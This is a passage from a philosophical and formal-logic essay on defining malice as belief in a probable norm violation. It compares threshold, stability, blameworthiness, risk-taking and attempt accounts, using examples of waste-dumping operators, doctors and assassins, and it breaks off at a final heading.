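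Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a probable proposition only if it is more probable than every alternative. In a fair lottery all the tickets are tied, so the killer would not believe that anyone in particular will survive. *Probabilistic Acceptance* gives a counterexample in which each ticket has a slightly different chance of winning, which removes the ties but barely changes the risks. Another option is to accept probable propositions one at a time, as long as each is consistent with those already accepted. With the device, the killer could then believe that the first 99 people on a list will survive, but not the hundredth, who is in no greater danger.

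It seems better to choose the description of V that matches the purpose of the norm. A rule against killing is broken whoever dies, so not knowing the victim's name should be no defence. The same choice arises for pollution. An operator that discharges waste through the channel has a 0.98 chance of fouling the river. If the current is equally likely to carry the waste to the left or right bank, and each bank's owner has a separate right to clean water, the chance of violating each right is only 0.49. Replacing a single norm against fouling the river with these two rights therefore makes the operator innocent.

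### Three hundred days of storage

Grouping actions can have the opposite effect. An operator that stores its waste for a day in the tank that leaks with probability 0.01 isn't malicious at any plausible threshold. But if it stores a new batch every day and the leaks are independent, the probability of at least one leak in n days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Days treated as one action | Probability of at least one leak | Malicious at t = 0.95? |
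|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | No |
| 30 | 0.26 | No |
| 100 | 0.63 | No |
| 300 | 0.951 | Yes |

The operator commits 300 innocent acts if a judge treats each day as a separate action, but is malicious if the judge treats the same 300 days as a single action. The result also depends on the wording of the norm. Under a permit that tolerates one leak in 300 days, a violation requires at least two leaks, and the probability of that is only about 0.80.

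The storage example has the same structure as the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author believes each statement in a long book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If the book has 300 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the author believes every one of them and also believes, with a probability of 0.951, that at least one is false.

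John Pollock distinguishes this paradox from the lottery paradox. In the lottery, learning the result for one ticket changes the probabilities for the others, so if 99 people have survived the device, the hundredth will certainly die. In the storage example, 299 days without a leak don't change the probability of a leak the next day. According to *Probabilistic Acceptance*, though, the distinction is less clear, because many real lotteries have independent tickets and still support a version of the lottery paradox.

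One way to count actions is to count the agent's choices. An operator that signs a contract to use the tank for 300 days makes one choice, with a 0.951 chance of a violation. An operator that decides afresh every morning makes 300 choices, each with a 0.01 chance, and is not malicious on any of those mornings. This method keeps the judge from grouping actions arbitrarily, but it rewards a company for never planning ahead. If the definition required certainty, the number of days would not matter, because the probability of a leak never reaches 1, but the operator would then never count as malicious, however long it used the tank.

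### Losing a belief by learning something

An operator that is certain of a violation remains certain after learning anything to which it gave a positive probability, but a belief that only requires high probability can be lost this way. Suppose the filter on the channel always hums when it is running, and the pipes make the same sound 5% of the time when the filter is off. Before listening, the operator gives a probability of 0.98 to a violation and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069 to hearing a hum. The probability of no hum is therefore 0.931, which is too low for the operator to believe that there will be no hum. If it hears one, the probability of a violation falls to 0.049/0.069, or about 0.71, and it no longer believes that discharging the waste will break the permit.

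A reasonable agent should respond this way, so a judge has to ask what the agent believed when it made its choice. More strangely, an agent can lose a belief by learning something it already believed. Suppose the killer hears the names of the survivors one at a time, in random order. After 80 names, each of the remaining 20 people has a 0.95 chance of surviving, so the killer still believes that each of them will survive. After the next name, each of the remaining 19 has a chance of 18/19, or about 0.947. The killer no longer believes that any particular one of them will survive, even though it already believed that each person named would survive.

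In the logic of *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, where belief means certainty, learning something that an agent already believes leaves its other beliefs unchanged. The standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, also rules out losing beliefs in this way.

*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) compares several principles of this kind and finds that the Lockean thesis supports only the weakest of them: learning something one already believes never turns another belief into its opposite. Even this requires a threshold above about 0.62. The number can be derived as follows:

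1. Suppose an agent believes both A and V. Then A has a probability of at least t, and "not V" has a probability of at most 1 − t.
2. After the agent learns A, the probability of "not V" is at most (1 − t)/t.
3. The agent cannot come to believe "not V" if (1 − t)/t is below t, which means that t² + t is above 1.
4. This is true when t is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.95 and the operator believes there will be a violation, V. If it then learns that something else it believed is true, the probability of "not V" can rise to at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The operator may therefore stop believing there will be a violation, but it cannot come to believe there will be none.

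### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, which he developed from 2013 onwards, keeps both high probability and closure under conjunction. The agent divides the possibilities into cells and takes the truth to lie in a set of these cells, the core W. It believes exactly the propositions that are true throughout W. If A and B are both true throughout W, then "A and B" is too, so the agent's beliefs are closed under conjunction.

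The core W must be stable, meaning that it stays more probable than not after the agent learns anything consistent with some part of it. With finitely many possibilities, this means that each possibility in W must be more probable than everything outside W combined. Choosing W as the smallest stable core with a probability of at least t preserves the threshold, because every belief is true throughout W and is therefore at least as probable as W.

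Flaminio and colleagues start from the Lockean view and prove that a set of threshold beliefs is closed under deduction exactly when it has a core of this kind. They also show that a core containing n possibilities must have a probability above n/(n + 1), which is about 0.990 for 100 possibilities. Closure is therefore hard to achieve for an agent that distinguishes many outcomes.

Thorn argued against deductive closure at conferences in 2006 but accepts that Leitgeb's work defeats that argument. It is formally possible for rational beliefs to be both highly probable and closed under deduction.

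But the agent's beliefs now depend on how it divides the possibilities. If the killer asks who will die, there are 100 equally likely answers. The only stable core contains all of them, so the killer believes that someone will die and has no belief about whether Ann will survive. This solves the lottery paradox. If the killer asks only whether the victim will be Ann, the two answers, "Ann" and "someone else", have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The core is then "someone else", so the killer believes that Ann will survive.

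An irrelevant detail can have the same effect. At the channel, the filter is off with probability 0.98 and on with probability 0.02. The core is "off", so the operator believes that discharging the waste leads to a violation. Suppose the operator also distinguishes the 100 possible values of the last two digits on the water meter, all equally likely. Each combination of "off" with a pair of digits has a probability of 0.0098, which is less than the 0.02 for all the "on" cases together. The core then has to expand to include every possibility, so the operator no longer believes that there will be a violation and no longer counts as malicious.

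A judge could prevent this by fixing the division as "violation" and "no violation". But with only two possibilities, the theory gives the same result as the simple threshold. To combine beliefs about two norms, the division has to cover both, and then closure can cost the agent beliefs that the simple threshold allowed. For the site operator with two independent violations at 0.96, there are four possibilities:

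- It breaks both rules, with probability 0.9216.
- It breaks only the waste permit, with probability 0.0384.
- It breaks only the noise limit, with probability 0.0384.
- It breaks neither rule, with probability 0.0016.

The first possibility alone is stable but falls short of 0.95. The smallest stable core that reaches the threshold contains the first three. The operator therefore believes that it will break at least one rule, but believes neither that it will break the waste permit nor that it will break the noise limit. It is no longer malicious under either rule, although neither the machine nor the operator's probabilities have changed. This seems worse than losing the conjunction, so a definition of malice should probably keep the simple threshold and do without closure.

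### What can a logic without conjunction prove?

In ordinary epistemic logic, an agent who believes A and believes B automatically believes "A and B". This rule fails for high probability, so logics of high probability need a different structure. For each situation, neighbourhood semantics lists the propositions the agent believes, and the list can contain both A and B without containing "A and B".

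Van Eijck and Renne use such a logic to combine a belief operator B, for probability strictly above a threshold c, with a knowledge operator K, for probability 1. Every situation in their models has a probability above 0, so whatever is certain is also true. Several rules hold at every threshold from 1/2 up, and each is useful in defining malice.

- K(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). An agent believes whatever it knows to follow from one of its beliefs. If an operator believes that discharging waste will foul the river, and knows that fouling the river breaks the permit, it believes that it will break the permit.
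- Kφ ∧ Bψ → B(φ ∧ ψ). An agent can combine something it knows with something it merely believes. If an operator knows that dumping breaks the waste permit and is 96% sure that it will also break the noise limit, it believes that it will break both.
- B(φ ∧ ψ) → (Bφ ∧ Bψ). An agent that believes it will break two rules believes that it will break each of them.

Another rule partly makes up for the loss of conjunction. If an agent believes every proposition on one list, and knows that at least as many propositions are true on a second list of the same length, it believes at least one proposition on the second list. Suppose an operator sends one load into the north river and another into the south river, without knowing which load goes where, and is 96% sure that each load is toxic. The number of polluted rivers always equals the number of toxic loads, so the probabilities that each river gets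 polluted add up to 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92, and at least one of them must be 0.96 or more. There is therefore at least one river that the operator believes it will pollute. The operator cannot avoid malice by shuffling the loads, although it could avoid a knowing violation by sending a single load into one of two rivers at random.

Another rule depends on the threshold for belief. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a lorry may spill its load at any one of 20 villages, but at no more than one. If, for each of 19 villages, the operator does not believe that it will be spared, then each of them has at least a 0.05 chance of a spill, for a total of at least 0.95. If a spill at the twentieth village is also possible, the total is above 0.95, so the operator believes that there will be a spill. The belief in a violation follows merely from the operator's failure to believe that the villages are safe.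 This rule doesn't help with the device that kills one person in 100, because the killer believes of each person that he or she will survive.

Van Eijck and Renne's basic logic proves only true statements about high probability, but not all of them. Building on work by Wolfgang Lenzen, they give a complete set of rules for a threshold of exactly 1/2. They left open, in 2014, the problem of finding a complete set for higher thresholds, including any that a definition of malice would use.

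## Does a probability threshold pick out the right agents?

The threshold definition misclassifies some agents, which is a more serious problem than giving up closure under conjunction. It depends only on how probable a violation is under the chosen action, not on what else the agent could have done, how serious the violation would be or why the agent acted.

### Doctors who lower the risk

*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. A doctor can give treatment A, B or C, which lower the probability of death to 55%, 30% and 10% respectively. Let V mean that the patient dies. With a threshold of 50%, a doctor who gives treatment A counts as malicious, even if B and C are out of stock and A is therefore the best treatment available.

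A higher threshold still misclassifies surgeons whose patients are sicker. If a patient would die with probability 99% without surgery and 96% with it, a surgeon who operates counts as malicious at t = 0.95. The inspector who visits failing plants also counts as malicious, because pollution follows 98% of her visits, even though it would always occur if she stayed at home.

People can also expect a violation that is almost entirely other people's doing. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who live by a lake. All the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish this year, and each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish. Suppose one of them puts that probability at 0.98 and keeps to his own limit. He still expects the fish to die after he acts, so he counts as malicious at t = 0.95.

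Gladyshev and colleagues discuss a version of the threshold that they had proposed earlier, with an extra condition. An agent is responsible only if the risk is above the threshold and the agent knew of an action that would have kept it at or below the threshold. Under this version, the surgeon, the inspector and the fisherman who keeps to his limit are not responsible. But, oddly, a stricter threshold can excuse the doctor who has all three treatments in stock. At a threshold of 20%, he is responsible if he gives A or B, because C was available. At 5%, every treatment is too risky, so he is not responsible whichever one he gives.

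### An assassin with a 5% chance

The threshold definition also misses some malicious agents. Suppose the assassin who fires from far away has a 5% chance of hitting his victim, and this is the best shot he will get. The definition doesn't classify him as malicious if the threshold is above 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would include him, but it would also include the innocent doctor who gives treatment C, after which the patient has a 10% chance of dying. No threshold classifies both correctly, because death is more likely after the doctor's action than after the assassin's.

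In an example from Streit, someone orders Alice and Bob to shoot an innocent person, and each of them can load either a bullet or a harmless blank. One bullet may kill the victim and two certainly will. Both load bullets. Suppose that a single bullet kills with probability 0.6 and that Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to load either. If she loads a bullet, the probability of death is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so she is not malicious at t = 0.95, even though she could have reduced that probability to 0.3 by loading a blank.

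### Stakes, reasons and a random number generator

If the same threshold, between 0.5 and 0.96, applies to every norm, an operator with a 0.96 chance of slightly exceeding a noise limit is malicious, but one that takes a 0.5 chance of killing a worker is not. The agent's reasons also make no difference, so an operator that dumps waste to prevent an explosion is not excused.

An agent can also evade the threshold by randomising. Suppose the plant operator connects its valves to a random number generator, which dumps the waste with probability 0.9 and otherwise stores it in the tank that leaks with probability 0.01. When the operator switches the generator on, the probability of a violation is:

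0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901

This probability is below 0.95, so the operator is not malicious. If it does the same every day for 300 days, it can expect to dump its waste on 270 of them without being malicious on any. Under a definition that requires certainty, it could avoid being malicious by using a valve that closes once in a million discharges. A threshold of 0.95 requires it to keep the river clean about one day in twenty, but it can still dump waste on the other days without counting as malicious.

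The operator could instead be judged by what it believes after the generator has produced its number. This works if an employee reads "dump" on a screen and then opens the valve, because the employee is certain of a violation and could still refuse. It doesn't work if the generator opens the valve itself and nobody can stop it, because the operator made its last choice, to switch the generator on, before the number was produced.

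The cut-off also draws a finer distinction than most evidence can support. Suppose two operators each use 1,000 days of records to estimate the risk of using the channel. The first finds that the filter was off on 949 days, and the second finds that it was off on 951. If both use the channel, only the second is malicious. But the standard error of each estimate is about 0.007, more than three times the difference between the two estimates, so chance alone could easily explain why only one operator is malicious.

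### How much difference did the action make?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the chosen action with its alternatives. The difference made by action a, relative to an alternative a′, is:

δ(a, a′, V) = max(0, Pr([A=a]V) − Pr([A=a′]V))

The difference made is how much more probable the violation is under a than under a′, or 0 if it is no more probable. It is 0 for everyone who chose the safest available option, including the surgeon, the inspector and a doctor who has only treatment A, so none of them counts as malicious on this measure. If all three treatments are available, the difference made is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 for treatment A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C.

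Small changes in probability now have small effects. The operators with estimates of 0.949 and 0.951 make differences of 0.939 and 0.941 compared with storage. Randomising also no longer helps an operator much, because the operator with the generator still makes a difference of 0.901 − 0.01 = 0.891.

The comparison is always about a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent that can pull a lever. If it does nothing, six people die. If it pulls the lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with probability only 0.2. Doing nothing therefore raises the probability of the sixth person's death by 0.8 and doesn't change the probability for the other five.

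### Discounting for cost

The difference made can't be the whole of blame, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with another example. Bob could save Tom's life only by giving up his own. He does nothing, and Tom dies. The difference made is 1, but few people would blame Bob. They therefore discount it by the cost of the alternative, which gives the degree of blameworthiness:

db(a, a′, V) = δ(a, a′, V) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

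Here c(a) is the expected cost of action a, and N is a number greater than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost matters. An action's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest degree it has relative to any alternative.

Suppose that storing the waste costs the plant operator $20,000 more than using the channel, and that N is $100,000. Relative to storage, the degree of blameworthiness for using the channel is:

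(0.98 − 0.01) × (100,000 − 20,000) / 100,000 = 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776

Relative to dumping it is 0, so the overall degree is 0.776. If storage cost $90,000 more, the degree would be only 0.097.

The last figure shows a risk in the discount for cost. The operator pollutes to save money, so if the judge treats the saving as a cost of the alternative, the operator becomes less blameworthy the more it gains from polluting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind costs such as effort, danger and emotional upheaval, but they leave the choice of what counts as a cost partly to whoever builds the model. They also expect N to vary with the situation and give no rule for setting it. A judge could set N according to the stakes, giving cost less weight when someone might die than when a river might be polluted.

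This measure of blame still leaves out justification. In the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that an agent who does so is fully blameworthy for that death, and use a separate account of intention to explain why most people approve. Similarly, the operator that dumps its waste to prevent an explosion makes a difference of 0.99 to the probability of pollution, and the discount helps it only if the judge counts the explosion as a harm of storing the waste.

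### Agents who make almost no difference

A fisherman who overfishes kills the fish only if exactly nine others overfish too. If he gives this a probability of 0.01, he believes that his overfishing raises the probability that the fish die by only 0.01. All 100 fishermen can be almost blameless by this measure, even if together they emptied the lake.

Friedenberg and Halpern respond by first measuring the blameworthiness of the group. They compare what happened with what the fishermen could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the blame according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the group gets little blame. They then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much blame each member adds across all the orders in which the group could form. Since the group's blame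 is at most 1, each of 100 identical fishermen gets at most 0.01. This may be a fair way to divide a fine, but it is a poor measure of malice, because a person's attitude does not become more innocent when more people join in.

A more radical response is to ignore the agent's beliefs about what other people will do. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, do this because such beliefs let people evade responsibility. In a firing squad, every soldier can say that somebody else was almost certain to shoot. In another of their examples, one person may or may not load a gun before passing it to a second, who pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded. They hold the second person fully responsible even if the gun was empty. But they would also have to hold an actor who fires a prop gun fully responsible, however good his reasons for trusting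 the person who prepared it. A definition of malice based on beliefs can't ignore the actor's trust, because it is supposed to take such beliefs into account.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a murderer makes no difference to whether his victim dies. Jones poisons Smith's drink, and Smith dies. If Jones had not done so, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If the probability of this is 1, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, although he intended to kill Smith. They think this is reasonable, and compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They add that in real life nobody could be certain of such a thing. They may be right if the aim is to measure a person's influence on events, but if the same measure were used for malice, Jones would not count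 as malicious even though he poisoned Smith willingly.

### Two tests from a logic of risk-taking

Gladyshev and colleagues turn the comparison between actions into yes-or-no tests. In their logic, the state after an action records how probable each of its outcomes was. If the patient survives treatment A, Pr(V) is still 0.55 in that state, so the doctor's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the patient was lucky. The operator Y means "at the previous step". For a single agent i, leaving out a clause about groups, the tests are:

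- **Not choosing the safest option:** ∃r (Pr(V) ≥ r ∧ Y∃b Kᵢ[b]Pr(V) < r). The risk is at least r, and the agent knew of an action b that would have kept it below r.
- **Increasing the risk:** ∃r (Pr(V) > r ∧ Y(Pr(V) = r ∧ ∃b Kᵢ[b]Pr(V) ≤ r)). The risk was r before the agent acted and is now higher, and the agent knew of an action b that would not have raised it.

The number r comes from a fixed, finite list. Most probability logics can compare the probabilities of two propositions in the same state, but not the probability of one proposition in two different states. With a finite list, "there is an r" becomes a series of statements joined by "or", which the logic can express. Gladyshev and colleagues think a finite list is often enough in practice, since medicine leaflets sort side effects into categories such as "fewer than 1 in 1000". They prove that their axioms are complete and that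 a program can check a formula against a model in polynomial time.

The second example is a self-driving car on a highway, where the risk of an accident is normally 0.001%. Keeping the same speed leaves the risk unchanged, speeding up raises it to 0.005%, and stopping at a parking lot reduces it to 0. If the car must choose the safest option, it is at fault unless it stops, so it could never drive anywhere. If it only has to avoid increasing the risk, it is at fault only for speeding up, which seems right.

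However, the test of increased risk gives the wrong result for the doctor. All three treatments are better than the original 60%, so a doctor who gives A when C is available does not count as malicious, even if he chose A because he wanted the patient to die. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different situations need different definitions, and regard the logic itself as their main contribution.

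The test of increased risk also depends on the initial risk. If the plant's waste is already in the storage tank, the initial risk is 0.01, and the operator increases it by dumping the waste or using the channel. But suppose the waste is in a sealed vessel that cannot leak, and the operator must empty the vessel today. The initial risk is then 0, and all three options increase it. Since no action would have kept the risk at 0, the formula is false whatever the operator does, even if the operator dumps the waste.

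Another problem is that both formulas require the agent to know about the alternative, but not about the risk of the action it chose. Suppose an operator dumps a tank labelled "clean water" that in fact holds toxic waste. It knew that storing the contents could never carry a risk above 1%, so it fails the test of the safest option, although it had no idea that it was polluting the river. A definition of malice would need an extra condition. If a is the action that the agent took, one could write:

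∃r Y(Kᵢ[a]Pr(V) ≥ r ∧ ∃b Kᵢ[b]Pr(V) < r)

This formula is a reconstruction. It requires the agent to have known, before acting, that its choice was riskier than an alternative.

Gladyshev and colleagues also suggest adding a tolerance ε to the test of the safest option, so that the risk must be at least r + ε while a known alternative would have kept it below r. With a tolerance of 0.002%, the car may keep its speed but not speed up. This gives the right result without referring to the initial risk, but it brings back an arbitrary threshold, this time for the difference in risk instead of the risk itself.

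### Attempt

In Broersen's logic, an agent attempts V if no available choice gives V a higher chance than the one the agent makes, and at least one gives it a lower chance. The absolute probability doesn't matter, so the assassin who takes the best available shot is attempting to kill whether his chance of success is 5% or 95%. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket is an attempt to win the jackpot, even though the buyer will almost certainly lose, because not buying one gives no chance at all.

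In his work on moral luck, Broersen uses this operator to write a rule against attempting some harm D:

□([a xatt]D → [a xstit≥1]V)

An assassin who takes his best shot is certain to break a rule against attempts, even if he misses. If V stands for breaking that rule and not for the victim's death, he is malicious even under a definition that requires certainty.

But the definition of an attempt does not require the agent to want the result. In Broersen's model of a drunk driver, the driver can take a taxi, which avoids all risk, or drive home with a 0.1 chance of hitting somebody. Broersen adds a third option, which maximises the chance of hitting somebody or being stopped by the police, to show that driving home is negligent and not an attempt to hit anyone. Without the third option, driving home would be the most dangerous option and would count as an attempt to hit someone. The same reasoning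 would count a self-driving car that speeds up as attempting to crash.

Having a more dangerous option can also excuse an agent. An operator that uses the channel does not count as attempting to pollute the river, because dumping would have been more likely to pollute it. If the assassin could have walked up to his victim with a knife but chose a distant shot so that he could escape, he does not count as attempting to kill, even though he wants the victim dead and is trying to kill him.

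### Moral luck

An assassin who misses is lucky, and so is an operator that uses the channel on a day when the filter happens to run. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" for cases in which our moral judgment of people depends on things outside their control. Broersen denies that moral luck in outcomes exists, and regards the lucky and the unlucky drunk driver as morally alike.

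Broersen gives several reasons why the law should nevertheless care about outcomes. Evidence about risk is never perfect, so even if two drunk drivers have the same blood alcohol level, a court may suspect that the one who killed somebody was driving less carefully. The law also has to regulate a whole society, and it would send the wrong signal to others if a driver who killed someone got only a 300-euro fine. He admits that this involves "a certain level of scapegoat justice" towards the unlucky driver.

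Hiller and Heitzig reach a similar view through the example of somebody who sees a stranger drowning and hesitates, but by luck gets a second chance and saves the stranger. They argue that the rescuer still bears some responsibility for having risked the stranger's life.

Judging agents only by the probabilities they assigned before acting treats the assassin who misses like the one who hits, but it doesn't settle how much risk is too much or remove all luck. Broersen acknowledges Thomas Nagel's objection that denying luck in outcomes only moves the problem to character and intention. Under a belief definition, luck can also affect belief. Two equally careless operators may happen to read different pages of the filter's log and so estimate the risk at 0.94 and 0.96.

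### Malice or recklessness?

The table applies the definitions to the main cases and leaves out costs. The threshold is 0.5 for the doctor and 0.95 for everyone else, and the plant's waste starts in the storage tank. "Yes" means the agent is at fault.

| Agent | Threshold | Difference made | Not the safest option | Increased risk | Attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives A because nothing else is available | Yes | 0 | No | No | No |
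| Doctor who must choose a treatment gives A instead of C | Yes | 0.45 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assassin takes his best shot, at 5% | No | 0.05 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator uses the channel | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operator lets a generator dump with probability 0.9 | No | 0.891 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car keeps its speed | No | 0.00001 | Yes | No | No |
| Car speeds up | No | 0.00005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

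The difference made is the most informative column, but it doesn't settle which agents are malicious. A cut-off would bring back the problem of the two operators on either side of 0.95, and any cut-off above 0.05 would exclude the assassin. Without a cut-off, every agent that passes up a safer option is malicious to some degree, including a car that keeps its speed.

With the discount for cost, the measure reflects how much avoidable risk an agent took and how hard that risk was to avoid. This is close to recklessness as the *Model Penal Code* defines it. Under this measure, dumping waste into a river when storage is cheap is just an extreme case of recklessness.

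Some legal theorists would welcome this result. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012), in *The Essence of Culpability*, trace all culpability to acts that show insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests. According to a review of *Crime and Culpability*, the book that contains this chapter, they reduce the law's hierarchy of guilty mental states to recklessness. Someone who acts knowingly takes a risk believing that the probability of harm is close to 1, and someone who acts purposely takes some risk for a bad reason. In both cases, one can weigh the harm and its believed probability against the agent's reasons.

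This theory handles the difficult cases well. The assassin imposes only a 5% risk, but it is a risk of death and nothing justifies it. The doctor who gives treatment C imposes a 10% risk to save the patient. The operator with the random number generator has no better excuse than an operator that simply dumps its waste. The operator that prevents an explosion may be fully justified.

The theory also implies that punishment should not depend on whether harm actually occurs, which Simons lists among its controversial conclusions in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*. Walen describes the underlying idea in Kantian terms: people control their choices but do not control the results in the same way.

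One reply is that the reduction either keeps purpose under another name or loses a distinction that matters. A man who fires at a distant bottle for fun, knowing that he has a 5% chance of killing a passer-by, takes the same risk of the same harm as the assassin, and neither has a justification. If the assassin is worse because he wants his target dead, then his desire still counts, as one of his reasons. If he is not worse, the theory leaves out what most people mean by malice. The review describes both dimensions of recklessness as matters of belief, which suggests that the theory should treat the two men alike.

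Another reply is that a separate category for knowing violations preserves the distinction between certain harm and risked harm. Suppose one operator vents a gas that is sure to kill one worker, and another takes a 1% risk of an explosion that would kill a hundred. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. If their reasons are equally bad, a theory that only weighs risks against reasons can't easily explain why the first operator is worse. But the first operator has accepted a death as part of the plan, while the second can hope that nobody will die.

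Neither reply shows that the traditional ladder ranks people correctly. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, an article on the *Model Penal Code*, argues that someone who kills on purpose but reluctantly often shows more concern for the victim than a callous person who kills recklessly. If concern is what matters, probability is an unreliable guide to it, because an agent can be certain of causing harm and regret it deeply, or take a small risk without caring who gets hurt.

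To pick out knowing violators rather than everyone who takes a risk, a definition could combine two of the measures. An agent would be malicious if it believed that a violation was highly probable and knew of a practical alternative that would have made the violation much less probable. This definition excludes the surgeon, the inspector and the fisherman who keeps to his limit, and it still includes the operator that uses the channel. It also excludes the fishermen who overfish and the operator with the random number generator, which is harder to accept. The assassin is excluded too, and no measure of probability seems able to include him without also including the man who shoots at bottles.

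## Can a record of violations show what the agent believed?

Applying any version of the belief definition requires evidence of what the agent believed, but an agent accused of a violation has good reason to deny expecting it. An investigator may have little more than a record of what the agent did and how often a violation followed.

### Violations that always follow

Suppose a violation follows every time an operator dumps a tank. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves a principle that covers this case. If some condition φ always holds when an agent does α, then the agent always knows φ when it does α. The paper's example is a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine cannot contact the bank, it has to refuse even a rich customer, because it cannot tell her from a poor one.

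The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent does α in some situation without knowing φ.
2. Then there is another possible situation, which the agent cannot tell from this one, where φ is false.
3. The agent has the same information in both situations, so it does α in both.
4. So φ does not always hold when the agent does α.

Step 3 requires what Moses calls a conscious action, meaning that the agent's information at the time fully determines whether it acts.

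If φ is "a violation will follow", an operator whose dumping always leads to a violation knows φ whenever it dumps. Here "always" means in every possible case, including those that never occurred. An operator might have dumped fifty unlabelled tanks, all of which held waste. If any of them could have held clean water, the operator did not know that they would foul the river. The verdict therefore depends on what the investigator decides was possible.

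Moses also uses "know" in a weak sense, ascribing knowledge from the outside without requiring the agent to work anything out. In his example, the switch of a bedside lamp knows, when it is off, that the lamp is unlit. By this standard, a valve that opens only onto the river knows that it is polluting. The principle therefore establishes that an agent had the relevant information, but not that it drew the conclusion.

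A stronger version holds for actions that several agents can only perform together. If two plants release their waste only at the same moment, and a violation always follows, the violation is common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Neither can then claim that it thought the other was unaware of the violation.

### Alice fires anyway

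Most records are less regular than this. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, extend the principle to conditions that hold only with some probability. In their example, Alice and Bob should fire at the same moment if Alice has a "go" signal, and neither should fire if she doesn't. When Alice fires, Bob must fire too with a probability of at least 0.95. The network loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If Alice has the signal, they proceed as follows:

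1. Alice sends Bob two messages.
2. Bob replies "Yes" if he received at least one of them, and "No" if he received neither.
3. Alice fires, whatever she has heard. Bob fires if he received at least one message.

Both messages fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so when Alice fires, Bob fires too with probability 0.99. But her belief that he will fire depends on his reply:

| What Alice hears | Probability | Her belief that Bob will fire |
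|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

About nine times in a thousand, Alice fires while certain that Bob will not. The protocol still does better than it has to. Her average degree of belief is:

0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99

This equals the probability that Bob fires when she does. Zamir and Moses prove that, if an independence condition holds, the agent's expected degree of belief in φ when it does α always equals the probability that φ holds when it does α. They define the agent's degree of belief as the true probability of φ given the agent's information, so averaging it over everything the agent might have learned gives back the overall probability.

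### From firing to violations

Zamir and Moses have in mind protocols that are meant to succeed, but the mathematics also applies to unwelcome conditions. The applications to violations below are not theirs.

If a violation follows an operator's discharges with probability 0.99, the operator's average degree of belief in a violation when it discharged was also 0.99. Its belief was therefore below 0.9 in at most a tenth of cases. If it had been below 0.9 more often, the average would be less than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, even if the operator was certain in all the other cases.

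A corollary by Zamir and Moses, applied to violations, implies that if a violation follows an action with probability 1 − ε², then in at least 1 − ε of the cases where the agent took the action, it believed to degree at least 1 − ε that a violation would follow. With ε = 0.1, a violation rate of 99% implies a belief of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of those cases.

A more general version of the result allows the two numbers to differ. If the probability is at least 1 − δε, the agent's belief was at least 1 − ε in at least 1 − δ of the cases. This is useful when a definition of malice has a fixed threshold for belief, such as 0.95:

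| Probability of a violation | What the corollary guarantees | Cases in which belief was at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Belief of 0.86 in 86% of cases | At least 60% |
| 0.99 | Belief of 0.90 in 90% of cases | At least 80% |
| 0.9975 | Belief of 0.95 in 95% of cases | At least 95% |

The operator that discharges waste through the channel is in the top row. If its beliefs were accurate, it was malicious at the 0.95 threshold in at least 60% of its discharges, no matter how its information varied from day to day.

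If the violation rate is below the threshold, the agent's belief need never reach the threshold. If the two are equal, Zamir and Moses prove that the belief must reach the threshold in at least one possible case, but such cases can be arbitrarily rare. In an example adapted from theirs, a tank holds waste with probability 0.95, and the operator always dumps the contents. With probability 0.01, a laboratory report first confirms that the tank holds waste. If no report arrives, the probability of waste is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495. The operator commits a violation 95% of the time, but the operator's belief reaches the 0.95 threshold only 1% of the time.

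All these figures are probabilities, which an investigator can only estimate from a record. If the observed rate is 0.99 but the true probability is 0.98, the guaranteed share of malicious discharges falls from 80% to 60%.

An operator can also dilute its record with harmless actions. Suppose it knowingly dumps waste 90 times and clean water 10 times. Its violation rate is 0.9, so the corollary guarantees only that it believed a violation was at least about 68% likely in at least about 68% of cases. In fact, it was certain of a violation in 90% of cases.

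### What did the agent believe on a particular day?

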